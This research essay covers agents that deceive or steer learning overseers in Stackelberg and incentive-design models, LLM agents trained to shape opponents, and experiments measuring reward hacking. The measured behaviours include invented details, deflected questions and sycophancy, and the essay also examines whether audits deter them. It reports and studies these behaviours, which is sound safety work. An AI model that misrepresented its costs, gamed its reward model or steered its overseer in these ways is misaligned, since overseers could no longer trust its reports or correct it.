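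Other research suggests that this gap matters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language model agents to influence how other agents learn in simple two-player games. The trained agents learned to cooperate with some opponents long enough to exploit them later. Rawat cites a survey in which Tacchetti and colleagues warn that planners trained on models of human behaviour are not robust to people who expect to be modelled. Recent theoretical work includes manipulative agents from the start. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), agents give up reward now to distort what the incentive designer learns, and in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026), they imitate people with different preferences.

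Researchers could test for steering in the AI Economist by changing the period over which agents count reward. They would train one group of agents as before, and another whose reward covers several of the planner's updates. If the planner learned to tax skilled agents less in the second group, even though both groups had the same skills and costs, that would be evidence of steering.

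## Agents that misrepresent themselves to an overseer that learns

A tax planner cannot easily tell an agent's real response to its taxes from a pretence. Game theorists have studied when such pretence benefits the agent, mostly using Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a rule and a follower responds to it. Here the overseer is the leader and the agent is the follower.

If an overseer knows the agent's payoffs (what the agent gains or loses from each outcome), the overseer can predict how the agent will respond to each rule and commit to the best one. Otherwise, the overseer can try to learn the payoffs from the agent's responses. The agent can then respond as if its payoffs were different, for example by exaggerating how much it loses by doing a task or by concealing an ability.

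### Waiting for a better offer

Suppose an overseer needs a task done in each of 20 rounds but doesn't know that it costs the agent 1 each time. The overseer offers 1 in the first round, raises the offer by 1 each round until the agent accepts, and then keeps paying that amount. If the agent accepts 2, the first offer that leaves it a profit, it nets 1 in each of the last 19 rounds, or 19 in total. If it waits for 5, it earns nothing for four rounds and then nets 4 in each of the other 16, or 64 in total.

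| Offer the agent accepts | Total profit over 5 rounds | Total profit over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 4 | 64 |
| 11 | 0 | 100 |

Over five rounds, waiting for 5 earns no more than accepting 2, although a shorter wait earns more. Over 20 rounds, the agent does best by waiting for 11, and the overseer then estimates the task's cost at about ten times its true value.

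As with other forms of steering, training reinforces waiting only if the training counts reward over enough rounds. With no final round and a constant discount factor, waiting for 3 instead of 2 doubles the profit per round but delays it by one round, so the agent gains by waiting for 3 if the discount factor is above 0.5.

### How much an agent can gain

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a leader can limit such gains. In its example, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher loses 1 if caught. Depending on black-market prices, a successful raid is worth either 3 in the first area and 1/3 in the second (type A), or 1 in both (type B). The two types are equally likely. The ranger loses 1 if a raid succeeds, and gains 1 for a catch in the first area or 0.99 for one in the second.

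Against type A, the ranger should patrol the first area three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects to earn 0 in either area, and the ranger earns 0.5 on average. Against type B, the ranger should divide the time equally, and both expect to earn 0. But if a type A poacher behaves like type B, the ranger patrols the first area only half the time. The poacher raids it and earns an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, while the ranger's average falls from 0.5 to 0.

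In Gan and colleagues' remedy, the ranger patrols the first area slightly more than half the time when the poacher behaves like type B. A real type B poacher then prefers the second area, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005. To keep imitating type B, a type A poacher must also raid the second area, where it expects to lose 1/3, so it does better by being honest. Across both types, the ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 against honest poachers and 0 if the ranger ignores the deception.

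The remedy works only if the poacher has to keep up the imitation. If the ranger stopped learning and kept the patrols fixed, a type A poacher could return to the first area and earn almost 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case for future work.

Gan and colleagues prove that finding the best remedy is NP-hard when there are many possible types, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. With 100 types, a simple method guarantees the leader only a hundredth of the best achievable payoff, and no fast method can guarantee much more unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. But suppose the leader may choose at random among several responses to each type and considers only policies under which honesty is the follower's best choice. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then find the best of these policies quickly.

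The danger may be smaller in typical games than in these examples. When Gan and colleagues generated games at random, a leader that naively trusted a deceitful follower usually did almost as well as it would have against an honest one. Deception can even help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower that convincingly pretends to like cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate, which leaves both better off. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) also finds that a leader that starts without information can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games.

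But random games are a poor guide to pay and grading. In Gan and colleagues' simulations, deception mattered most when the two sides' interests were partly opposed, as they are when an employer and a worker negotiate pay. Deception also did more damage when the follower could be one of many types.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) drops the fixed list of types and lets the follower imitate any payoffs. In one of its examples, restated here in terms of pay, an overseer gains 1 when the agent works without pay and nothing when it pays the agent 1 for the work. The agent can instead do something else worth 0.1 to it. If the overseer knows this, it pays 10% of the time, which is just enough to make the agent work. The overseer then keeps 0.9 per round on average and the agent gets 0.1. If the agent behaves as if its alternative were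 worth 0.99, the overseer has to pay 99% of the time, and the agent gets nearly ten times as much. This factor grows without limit as the true value of the alternative approaches zero.

Birmpas and colleagues also prove that a follower can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least the maximin value, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself however the follower responds. The follower can compute which payoffs to imitate in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably as the game gets larger. In this sense, deceiving a leader is easier than designing one that resists deception.

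The theorem suggests that having another way to get the work done would limit what the agent can take, even if the overseer detects nothing. In the pay example, the maximin value is 0 because the overseer gets nothing if the agent refuses to work. If the designer had an alternative worth 0.6 per round, the agent could not push the overseer below 0.6, and so could get at most 0.4 for itself.

### What the agent has to know

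Birmpas and colleagues assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. If it doesn't, deception seems much harder. Yu and Chen (2024) argue in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* that a follower that sees only its own rewards cannot manipulate the leader and should choose its best response each time.

An agent's ignorance of the overseer's payoffs is weak protection if the agent can experiment. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the follower starts with no information about the leader's payoffs. It pretends to have various payoffs of its own and observes which rule the leader adopts in response. The number of trials it needs to find the best deception grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This works only if the leader doesn't realise that one follower is behind all the trials, but Chen and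 colleagues point out that people can easily open many accounts with an online service. A developer's agents could also conceal that their trials are connected, without anyone intending it, if thousands of copies faced one overseer and a shared training process collected the results.

The agent that waits for a higher offer needs even less information. It only has to discover that refusing today raises the offer tomorrow.

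### Overseers that learn from their own results

Some overseers don't estimate the agent's payoffs. They try different rules and use whichever works best. Computer scientists judge such learners by their regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned over all rounds than the learner did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other side does, but the learner can still be fooled.

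Yu and Chen give an example with two rules for the leader and two responses for the follower. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Rule 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower chooses response 1 under either rule, because it gives the follower a higher reward. The leader learns that rule 1 earns it 0.3 and rule 2 earns it 0.2, so it settles on rule 1, which leaves the follower with 0.1. A strategic follower chooses response 2 whenever the leader tries rule 1. This reduces the follower's reward by 0.05 each time, but rule 1 now earns the leader only 0.1. The leader therefore settles on rule 2, and the follower gets 1.

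Suppose the leader tries rule 1 in 50 of 1,000 rounds and uses rule 2 in the rest. It earns 50 × 0.1 + 950 × 0.2 = 195. Using rule 2 throughout would have earned 200, so the average regret is only 0.005 per round. If the follower had been honest, using rule 1 throughout would have earned 300. Regret leaves out this loss because it compares the leader's choices only under the responses the follower actually gave. To a designer monitoring regret, the overseer would look as if it had learned almost perfectly.

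More generally, *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a strategic player facing a no-regret learner can earn, on average, almost as much as if it could commit to a strategy first and have the learner respond. The agent therefore acts as the leader, the player who commits first, even though the overseer announces the rules. Against some common learning methods, which favour whichever action has the best average record, the agent can earn even more.

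A stricter standard, called no swap regret, removes this extra gain. A learner meets it if it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with a different action. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a strategic player cannot do better against such a learner, in the long run, than by committing first. This holds for games with a fixed set of actions and payoffs that both sides know, and convergence can be very slow. The stricter standard would not help the leader in Yu and Chen's example, because the follower there uses one fixed pattern of responses and rule 2 is the best reply to that pattern.

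### What a pretence costs

In many of these results, an agent can easily misrepresent itself. In Gan and colleagues' model, for example, the follower reports a type and the leader believes it at once. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, from October 2026, Andrea Araldo and colleagues object that a real regulator learns from what people do. To convince the regulator of a false profile, a person has to act it out, which means giving up choices they would have preferred.

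Their regulator offers people money to choose a greener option, such as cycling, and offers more to those who seem to need more persuasion. Someone who already likes cycling may drive more often to look like a committed driver and get a better offer. Their net gain in any round is what they gain from better offers minus what they lose by acting against their own preferences. The same calculation applies to the agent that waits for an offer of 5 instead of 2. It gives up 1 in each of three rounds and gains an extra 3 in each of sixteen, for a net gain of 48 − 3 = 45.

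Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain in round t:

gain ≤ R × √((t − 1) × D / 2)

R is the difference to the person between the highest and lowest offers. D measures how easily an observer could tell the false profile from the true one by a single choice. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, at the offer where the two profiles differ most.) The limit rises with t because a longer record of choices can shift the regulator's estimate further. If C is the smallest possible cost of the pretence per round, pretence cannot pay in any round before

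t = 1 + (2 / D) × (C / R)²

Suppose someone values cycling at 1 more than driving, cycles on 60% of days, and considers imitating someone who cycles on 50% of days. Offers range from 0 to 0.4 per ride, and we assume for simplicity that they have little effect on how often people cycle. The person loses at least 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per day by pretending, R is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and D is about 0.02. Pretending therefore cannot leave them better off during the first 25 days. After that it may or may not, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the gain.

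The regulator can benefit from being bad at telling people apart. When D is small, the regulator learns slowly, so the person has to keep up the pretence for longer before it has any effect. The overseer with the rising offers could also learn more slowly. If it raised its offer only after four refusals, an agent that accepted an offer of 2 would earn 16 over 20 rounds, and the most it could earn by waiting for a higher offer would be 24. The most an agent could gain by waiting would therefore fall from 81 to 8. But an honest agent would also go without work for four rounds instead of one.

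Araldo and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation based on records of how people travel in London. They fitted three traveller profiles, which turned out to favour cycling, public transport and driving, and calculated offers of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively for choosing to cycle. When the simulated regulator inferred profiles from past choices, travellers lost more than they gained by pretending to have a different profile. Travellers did gain by lying when the regulator accepted whichever profile they claimed.

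This is good evidence that earlier models exaggerated the problem, but mainly when the agents are people. Araldo and colleagues assume that anyone who pretends imitates a single profile in every round, and they rule out the long-term planning that reinforcement learning can produce. A trained agent could be more selective. It could drive on rainy days, when it loses little by missing the ride, and so build the same record while giving up less. The stakes were also small, and higher offers would raise R without raising C.

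### What recent incentive algorithms assume

Several recent algorithms learn what agents want while setting their incentives. Most come with a proof that the overseer's losses become small over time, and most of those proofs assume that agents ignore how their behaviour affects later incentives.

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a planner alternates between random test payments and the payments its current estimates recommend. It assumes that each agent immediately chooses its best response to the current payment, which Vasileiou and colleagues call an idealised model. This assumption matters because an agent's best response can reveal its private costs. For example, suppose producing x units costs an agent θx²/2, where only the agent knows θ. If the planner pays s per unit, the agent's best response is x = s/θ, so one response reveals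 θ.

Suppose the true θ is 2 and the planner's target is 5 units. At a test payment of 6 per unit, an honest agent makes 3 units. The planner infers that θ is 2 and pays 10 per unit from then on, so the agent earns 50 − 25 = 25 per round. If the agent makes only 2 units in the test, the planner infers that θ is 3 and pays 15 per unit from then on. The agent then makes 5 units and earns 75 − 25 = 50 per round. The pretence reduces its earnings from 9 to 8 in the test round and raises them by 25 in every later round.

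The planner's own records would show a success, because regret in this paper measures how far the agents' output is from the target, and the deceitful agent hits the target exactly. The planner pays 50% more than it needs to, but that doesn't count as regret.

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a later version of the method. It also assumes that agents respond only to current incentives, but it would reduce this particular gain. The planner sets the total payment for reaching the target in advance and adjusts only how the payment changes if the agent makes more or less. If that total is 50, an agent that exaggerates its costs and makes 5 units still gets 50. It could earn more by suddenly making 7.5 units, but this would reveal its true costs. The planner fixes the total to make payments match its budget, so the protection is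 a side effect.

Other algorithms have similar limits:

- Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, study a designer who pays several agents to label images without knowing the right labels. The designer learns from the reports how agents' observations are related, and lowers payments as the estimates improve. Reports stay truthful with high probability, but only if each agent cares about the current round alone and the others are honest. An agent that cared about later rounds might mislabel early images to distort the estimates that set its future pay.
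- In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents do plan ahead, but only within a season. They take each season's incentives as given, so they never change their behaviour to get better incentives in the next one.
- *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) lets a leader pay a follower while learning what it values, and assumes that the follower always takes the best immediate option.

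*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more robust guarantee for a designer who works out agents' payoffs from how they respond to payments. If an agent gets 0.7 from one action and 0.4 from another, an extra payment of 0.3 for the second action makes the agent indifferent, which reveals the gap. A learning agent also reacts to past payments, so the designer cannot simply try payments until the agent switches. The designer instead chooses payments with its own no-regret algorithm, which tries to minimise the agent's total reward. Over time, the average payments settle at the values that cancel the differences in payoff between the agent's actions.

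The proof covers any agents whose total regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √T, even if one program coordinates them all. Some far-sighted agents meet this condition, including the agent that waits for an offer of 5. If it had accepted every offer, it would have earned 70 over 20 rounds instead of 64. Its regret is 6, and would still be 6 after 2,000 rounds. The proof covers agents that pretend for a while and then stop, because the designer collects enough data to outweigh the pretence.

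The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that keeps pretending. If the constant is 1, an agent that gives up 0.5 in each round of pretence and has no other regret can pretend in about 2,000 of a million rounds before it breaks the condition. The deceitful producer in the earlier example gives up some profit in every round, because at 15 per unit it would earn most by making 7.5 units. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which puts it outside the guarantee.

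Other results cover agents that care about the future, but less than the overseer does. Chen and colleagues describe 2022 work by Haghtalab and others, in which a leader who does not discount the future learns from followers who do, and gets them to respond honestly. One way for the overseer to use this difference in patience is to delay updating its rule. Suppose an agent can give up 1 now to gain 4 when the rule is updated. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a delay of 14 rounds reduces the value of that gain to about 0.9, which is less than the agent gave up, so it no longer benefits from pretending. With a factor of 0.99, the delay has to be about 140 rounds, and if the agent doesn't discount at all, no delay is long enough.

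A designer who trains the agents can choose how far ahead they are trained to look, but if the overseer deals with other companies' agents, its designer can't choose this and may not know it.

### Agents trained to influence other learners

The agents discussed so far in this section exist only in mathematical models, but researchers have also trained real agents to influence how other agents learn, which they call opponent shaping. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats other agents as part of a fixed environment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA (2018) introduced opponent shaping by giving each agent an explicit model of how its opponent would update. The later method M-FOS (2022) needs no such model. It treats the opponent's learning as part of a larger game, so an agent can find out by trial and error which behaviour leads the opponent to learn something useful to the agent.

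A newer method, Advantage Alignment, works with more than two agents and in more complex environments. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's usual behaviour. Ordinary training reinforces actions according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term for each other agent:

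own advantage + c × (sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage)

Here c is a positive constant, and older advantages count for less in the sum. Suppose c is 0.5, and an action harms the agent by 0.5 but benefits the other agent by 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and training reinforces the action. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.5, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to be generous to the other agent when its own past advantages add up to a positive number, and harsh when they add up to a negative one.

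Like a LIO agent, an agent trained in this way might teach an overseer to be lenient. If the overseer is still learning and is rewarded for the quality of the agent's work, the agent could work well after lenient verdicts and badly after strict ones.

The language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* played repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In the most one-sided result, the agent trained to shape its opponent earned 0.99 per step, while the opponent lost 0.99. Extra information alone did not explain the advantage, because an agent that received a summary of all the interactions in the current episode, but was not trained to shape its opponent, did not gain the same control. The result also held when the researchers reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the actions.

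These opponents were equals playing simple games, and neither side set the other's rewards. There seems to be no published experiment in which agents learned to steer a trained incentive designer. The computation required may be part of the reason. A shaping agent learns from how its behaviour changes the other side's training, usually over many repetitions, and training a planner like the AI Economist's takes far longer than running a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Studying steering would take less computation with a planner that adapts within a prompt, like the one in Karten and colleagues' simulated economy, because it needs no retraining.

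## Reward models studied as regulators

Agents that steer a learning overseer have so far appeared mostly in theory and in simple games, but researchers have now measured language models gaming a fixed overseer during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a firm and the reward model that scores it as the firm's regulator.

### Rent and the capture index

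To measure how far a reward model overrates an agent, researchers need a better measure of quality, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of people and treats its score, the gold reward, as true quality. A smaller reward model learns from comparisons labelled by the large one. The agent learns only from the smaller model's score, the proxy reward, but the researchers can track both scores during training.

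Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It also happens in best-of-n sampling, where the agent writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest proxy reward. There, gold reward followed the formula

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen answers differ from the agent's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls to zero when d is 5.

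Economists say that a firm seeks rent when it works to obtain favourable treatment instead of producing something of value. Wang and colleagues measure both rewards in standard deviations on the same set of outputs, and define rent as the part of the proxy reward that gold reward does not support:

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

The capture index is the share of an agent's proxy gain that is rent:

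capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

Suppose training raises an agent's proxy reward by 2 and its gold reward by 1.2. Rent has risen by the difference, 0.8, and the capture index is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4. If further training adds 0.5 to the proxy reward and nothing to the gold reward, the index rises to 1 − 1.2/2.5 = 0.52. An index of 0 means the whole gain was real, and an index above 1 means quality fell.

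### The models in the experiment

Wang and colleagues used small open models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. They trained an agent and several reward models from each family's base model. All the reward models learned from one pool of 111,515 pairs of answers, which the three families had generated in equal shares.

When each reward model was trained on 20,000 pairs, Qwen agreed with the gold reward on 86.6% of new pairs, Llama on 79.7% and OLMo on 78.6%. This difference would have made it hard to separate the effects of a reward model's family and its accuracy, so Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen reward models on only 3,000 pairs. The Qwen and Llama reward models they used for reinforcement learning were both 79.8% accurate.

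The gold reward is the average of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Wang and colleagues checked it against two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family, which is unrelated to the agents. The judges agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 pairs. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided, but its choice depended on which answer came first on nearly a quarter of pairs.

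Each run trained a Qwen or Llama agent for 600 steps of reinforcement learning under a Qwen or Llama reward model, with three runs for each of the four combinations. A penalty discouraged the agents from drifting far from their starting behaviour.

### How much of the gain was rent

For Qwen agents, the capture index at the end of training was 0.41 under the Qwen reward model and 0.43 under the Llama one. For Llama agents, it was 0.61 and 0.66. Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama agents' higher values to a weaker starting point, which they think left those agents less real quality to gain.

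Gold reward levelled off without collapsing. In one run with a Qwen agent and a Qwen reward model, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Across the four combinations, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rent was mostly a transfer, like a subsidy that enriches a firm without reducing what it produces. The designer still loses something, because the score overstates the agent's progress and the last part of training wastes computing time.

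According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), however, quality under overoptimisation stops improving and eventually gets worse. Wang and colleagues think the penalty on drifting prevented this decline in their runs. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under two stronger ones. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty affected gold reward in much the same way as stopping training early. The plateau may therefore show only that the penalty kept the agents from drifting far enough for quality to fall.

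Some of the rent in best-of-n sampling is luck. If the proxy reward is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answer probably benefited from a favourable error. The capture index is then roughly 1 minus the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards, when both are measured in standard deviations. Both reward models had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, so the expected index is about 0.29. Wang and colleagues measured indices between 0.24 and 0.37 for the four combinations in best-of-n sampling.

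Luck explains less of the result in reinforcement learning. The trained agents write a new answer to each test prompt, so reward model errors that they cannot predict tend to average out. A capture index of 0.41 to 0.66 suggests that the agents learned to produce features that the reward model reliably overrates.

### Inventing details and deflecting questions

Wang and colleagues looked for those features by removing one feature at a time from finished answers and scoring the answers again. Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, accounted for 35% of the added rent when a Qwen agent trained under the Qwen reward model. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of resources for about 5%. Eight such features together explained 6% to 30% of the added rent. Longer answers were associated with 14% to 30%, which partly overlaps with the share explained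 by the other features.

The rest came partly from the claims in the answers. Wang and colleagues asked the agents about roughly 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest agent would say it could not verify them. The agents also answered 300 real factual questions.

| Agent | Reward model | Invented details | Real questions left unanswered | Real questions answered correctly |
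|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Agents trained under the Qwen reward model invented details almost every time. Those trained under the Llama reward model mostly deflected questions, usually by explaining how the user could look up the answer. A designer who tested only for invented details would have preferred the Llama reward model, although the Llama agent it trained could hardly answer a factual question.

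The reward models' scores help explain both habits. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two equally when the Qwen agent wrote them, but by the end of that agent's training it scored invented details about half a standard deviation lower. The gold reward was lower for invented details throughout.

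The Llama reward model's scores for the Llama agent's early answers are an exception to this pattern. Invented details also scored 0.56 higher than honest answers there, yet the agent learned to invent them less often. The estimate may be unreliable because the agent had given few honest answers to compare. Deflection may also have scored higher than either.

The agents already invented details in 83% to 95% of cases before reinforcement learning, so training with the Qwen reward model mainly removed the few honest answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because training and evaluation usually reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. The change under the Llama reward model was much larger, but Wang and colleagues counted unanswered questions separately only after seeing the first results, and they label this analysis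 exploratory.

It is unclear why the two reward models had such different preferences. One possible explanation is that they inherited them from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. Training on about 100,000 comparisons narrowed that gap, but a gap with Qwen remained. The Qwen reward model in the rent experiment had also learned from far fewer comparisons than the Llama one, which could explain some of the difference in their preferences.

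Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe the general problem with an economic model. An agent divides limited effort between several kinds of quality, and its reward counts only some of them. Let λ be the degree to which the reward, instead of the designer's real aims, drives its behaviour. If the designer values a kind of quality at w and the reward values it at r, the agent's weight on it, relative to the designer's, is

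λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

For anything the reward leaves out, r is 0 and the weight is 1 − λ. Suppose the designer values accuracy and detail equally, the reward counts detail at 1.5 times its true value and leaves out accuracy, and λ is 0.8. The weights are then 1.4 for detail and 0.2 for accuracy. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent puts 98% of its effort into detail, although the designer would want an equal split.

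### Why sycophancy paid but did not grow

A sycophantic model agrees with users even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer to each factual question. Within each agent, answers that followed the suggestion earned about the same proxy reward as those that did not, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, so each sycophantic answer carried more rent. But sycophancy did not increase during training. Among answers that chose one of the two options, the shift towards the wrong suggestion stayed within 9 percentage points of where it started.

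Sycophantic answers had high rent because their gold reward was low, but gold reward does not affect the agent's training. The agent received no extra reward for agreeing, so it had no incentive to agree more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition mathematically. Let p be the share of answers that agree with a false belief, and g the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting. When optimisation is weak, with strength b, the share changes by roughly

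b × p × (1 − p) × g

If p is 0.6, b is 0.2 and agreeing earns 0.5 more than correcting, sycophancy rises by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. If agreeing earns no more than correcting, sycophancy doesn't rise.

Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a false suggestion. Choosing answers by their reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports Wang and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy would have grown under a reward model that favoured it. OpenAI reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

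Wang and colleagues' training prompts rarely contained false beliefs, so the agents had few chances to learn sycophancy directly. This can't fully explain the result, because the prompts rarely asked unanswerable questions either, yet the agents' responses to those changed a great deal. The result is also very uncertain for Llama agents under the Llama reward model, which gave few definite answers.

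### Reward models from the same family

Stigler's theory suggests that regulators who come from the industry they oversee will favour it, but other economists argue that they will be better at spotting its tricks. Wang and colleagues test both ideas by comparing reward models that share the agent's base model with those that do not.

| Hypothesis | Why a shared origin might matter | Predicted effect on the capture index |
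|---|---|---|
| Capture | The agent can exploit blind spots that both models have | Higher with the same family |
| Expertise | The reward model recognises the agent's tricks | Lower with the same family |

In best-of-n sampling, reward models gave answers from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more rent than reward models from other families did. The gap was already present when the agent wrote only one answer, so selection did not cause it. Part of the gap arose because reward models overrated text to which their own base model assigned high probability.

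Optimising an agent against a reward model from its own family did not extract more rent than optimising it against one from another family. In best-of-n sampling, the capture index differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and other-family pairs, and by 0.6 points when the reward models were equally accurate. In reinforcement learning, at a matched distance from the starting agent, the difference was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 10.1). This interval includes moderate effects in either direction, so the experiment does not rule out either hypothesis.

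The results are consistent with a reward model giving agents from its own family a fixed bonus. Suppose two agents each gain 2 in proxy reward and 1.2 in gold reward, but the first agent's proxy reward is 0.1 higher throughout because it belongs to the same family as its reward model. Both agents have a capture index of 0.4, because the index counts only gains.

A head start of 0.1 is small, but it could matter when a reward model compares agents from different families. If two agents are equally good and their scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the favoured agent would win about 53% of comparisons. A vendor that could choose its product's scorer might therefore gain slightly by choosing one from the same family.

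The amount of training data mattered much more. With best-of-64 sampling, the average capture index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Gao and colleagues also found that more data reduced overoptimisation, although datasets below about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. They did not find a formula for the effect of dataset size, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so a designer cannot use their results to calculate how much data is enough.

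Wang and colleagues gave every reward model examples from all three families, so they tested only the effect of sharing a base model with the agent. They cite a study by Lucas Pinto in which monitors were better at detecting attacks from the model family used to calibrate them. An overseer may therefore gain expertise from seeing an agent's work, even if sharing a base model doesn't help.

### Rare severe audits and frequent mild ones

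Wang and colleagues then added audits to the training of Qwen agents under the Qwen reward model. They audited each answer with probability p, replacing its proxy reward with its gold reward and imposing a fine. The fine was F times the amount by which the answer's rent exceeded a tolerance, which they set so that 10% of the starting agents' answers had rents above it.

They compared three policies with the same expected fine, p × F = 1. By Becker's reasoning, these should deter equally well.

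Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2, a gold reward of 1.2 and rent 0.2 above the tolerance. If p is 0.02 and F is 50, an audit imposes a fine of 10 and reduces the answer's reward to −8.8. If p is 0.2 and F is 5, an audit imposes a fine of 1 and reduces the reward to 0.2. The expected fine is 0.2 in both cases.

The audits use gold reward during training, so gold reward is no longer an independent measure of the result. Wang and colleagues instead measured how often the two Gemma judges preferred the trained agent's answer to the starting agent's on 300 prompts.

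| Training condition | Share of answers audited | Judges prefer the trained agent | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Fine multiplier of 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Fine multiplier of 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Fine multiplier of 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Gold reward without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. On average, a tenfold increase in the audit rate p raised the judges' preference by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came as p rose from 2% to 5%. Auditing 20% of answers required four times as many audits as auditing 5%, but raised the preference by only another half a percentage point.

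The rare audits halved the capture index, but the judges thought the agent had barely improved. The audits seem to have reduced the proxy reward the agent could gain through rent without teaching it to write much better answers. A designer who looked only at the capture index would have overestimated the audits' benefit.

This is partly because rare, large fines make the training signal more erratic. Each training step used 512 answers. At the start, auditing 2% of them would mean checking about ten and fining one for exceeding the tolerance, while auditing 20% would mean checking about a hundred and fining ten. In the numerical example, the fine has a standard deviation of 1.4 with rare audits and 0.4 with frequent ones.

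A large fine also distorts the scores of other answers. The training method compares each answer with the average of the seven others to the same prompt. If one of the eight is fined 10, the average for each of the others falls by about 1.4, so even poor answers may look good. A few answers could also dominate an update. Wang and colleagues found that the most extreme score, relative to this average, was −28.7 under the rarest audits, −7.5 under the most frequent and −1.3 without audits.

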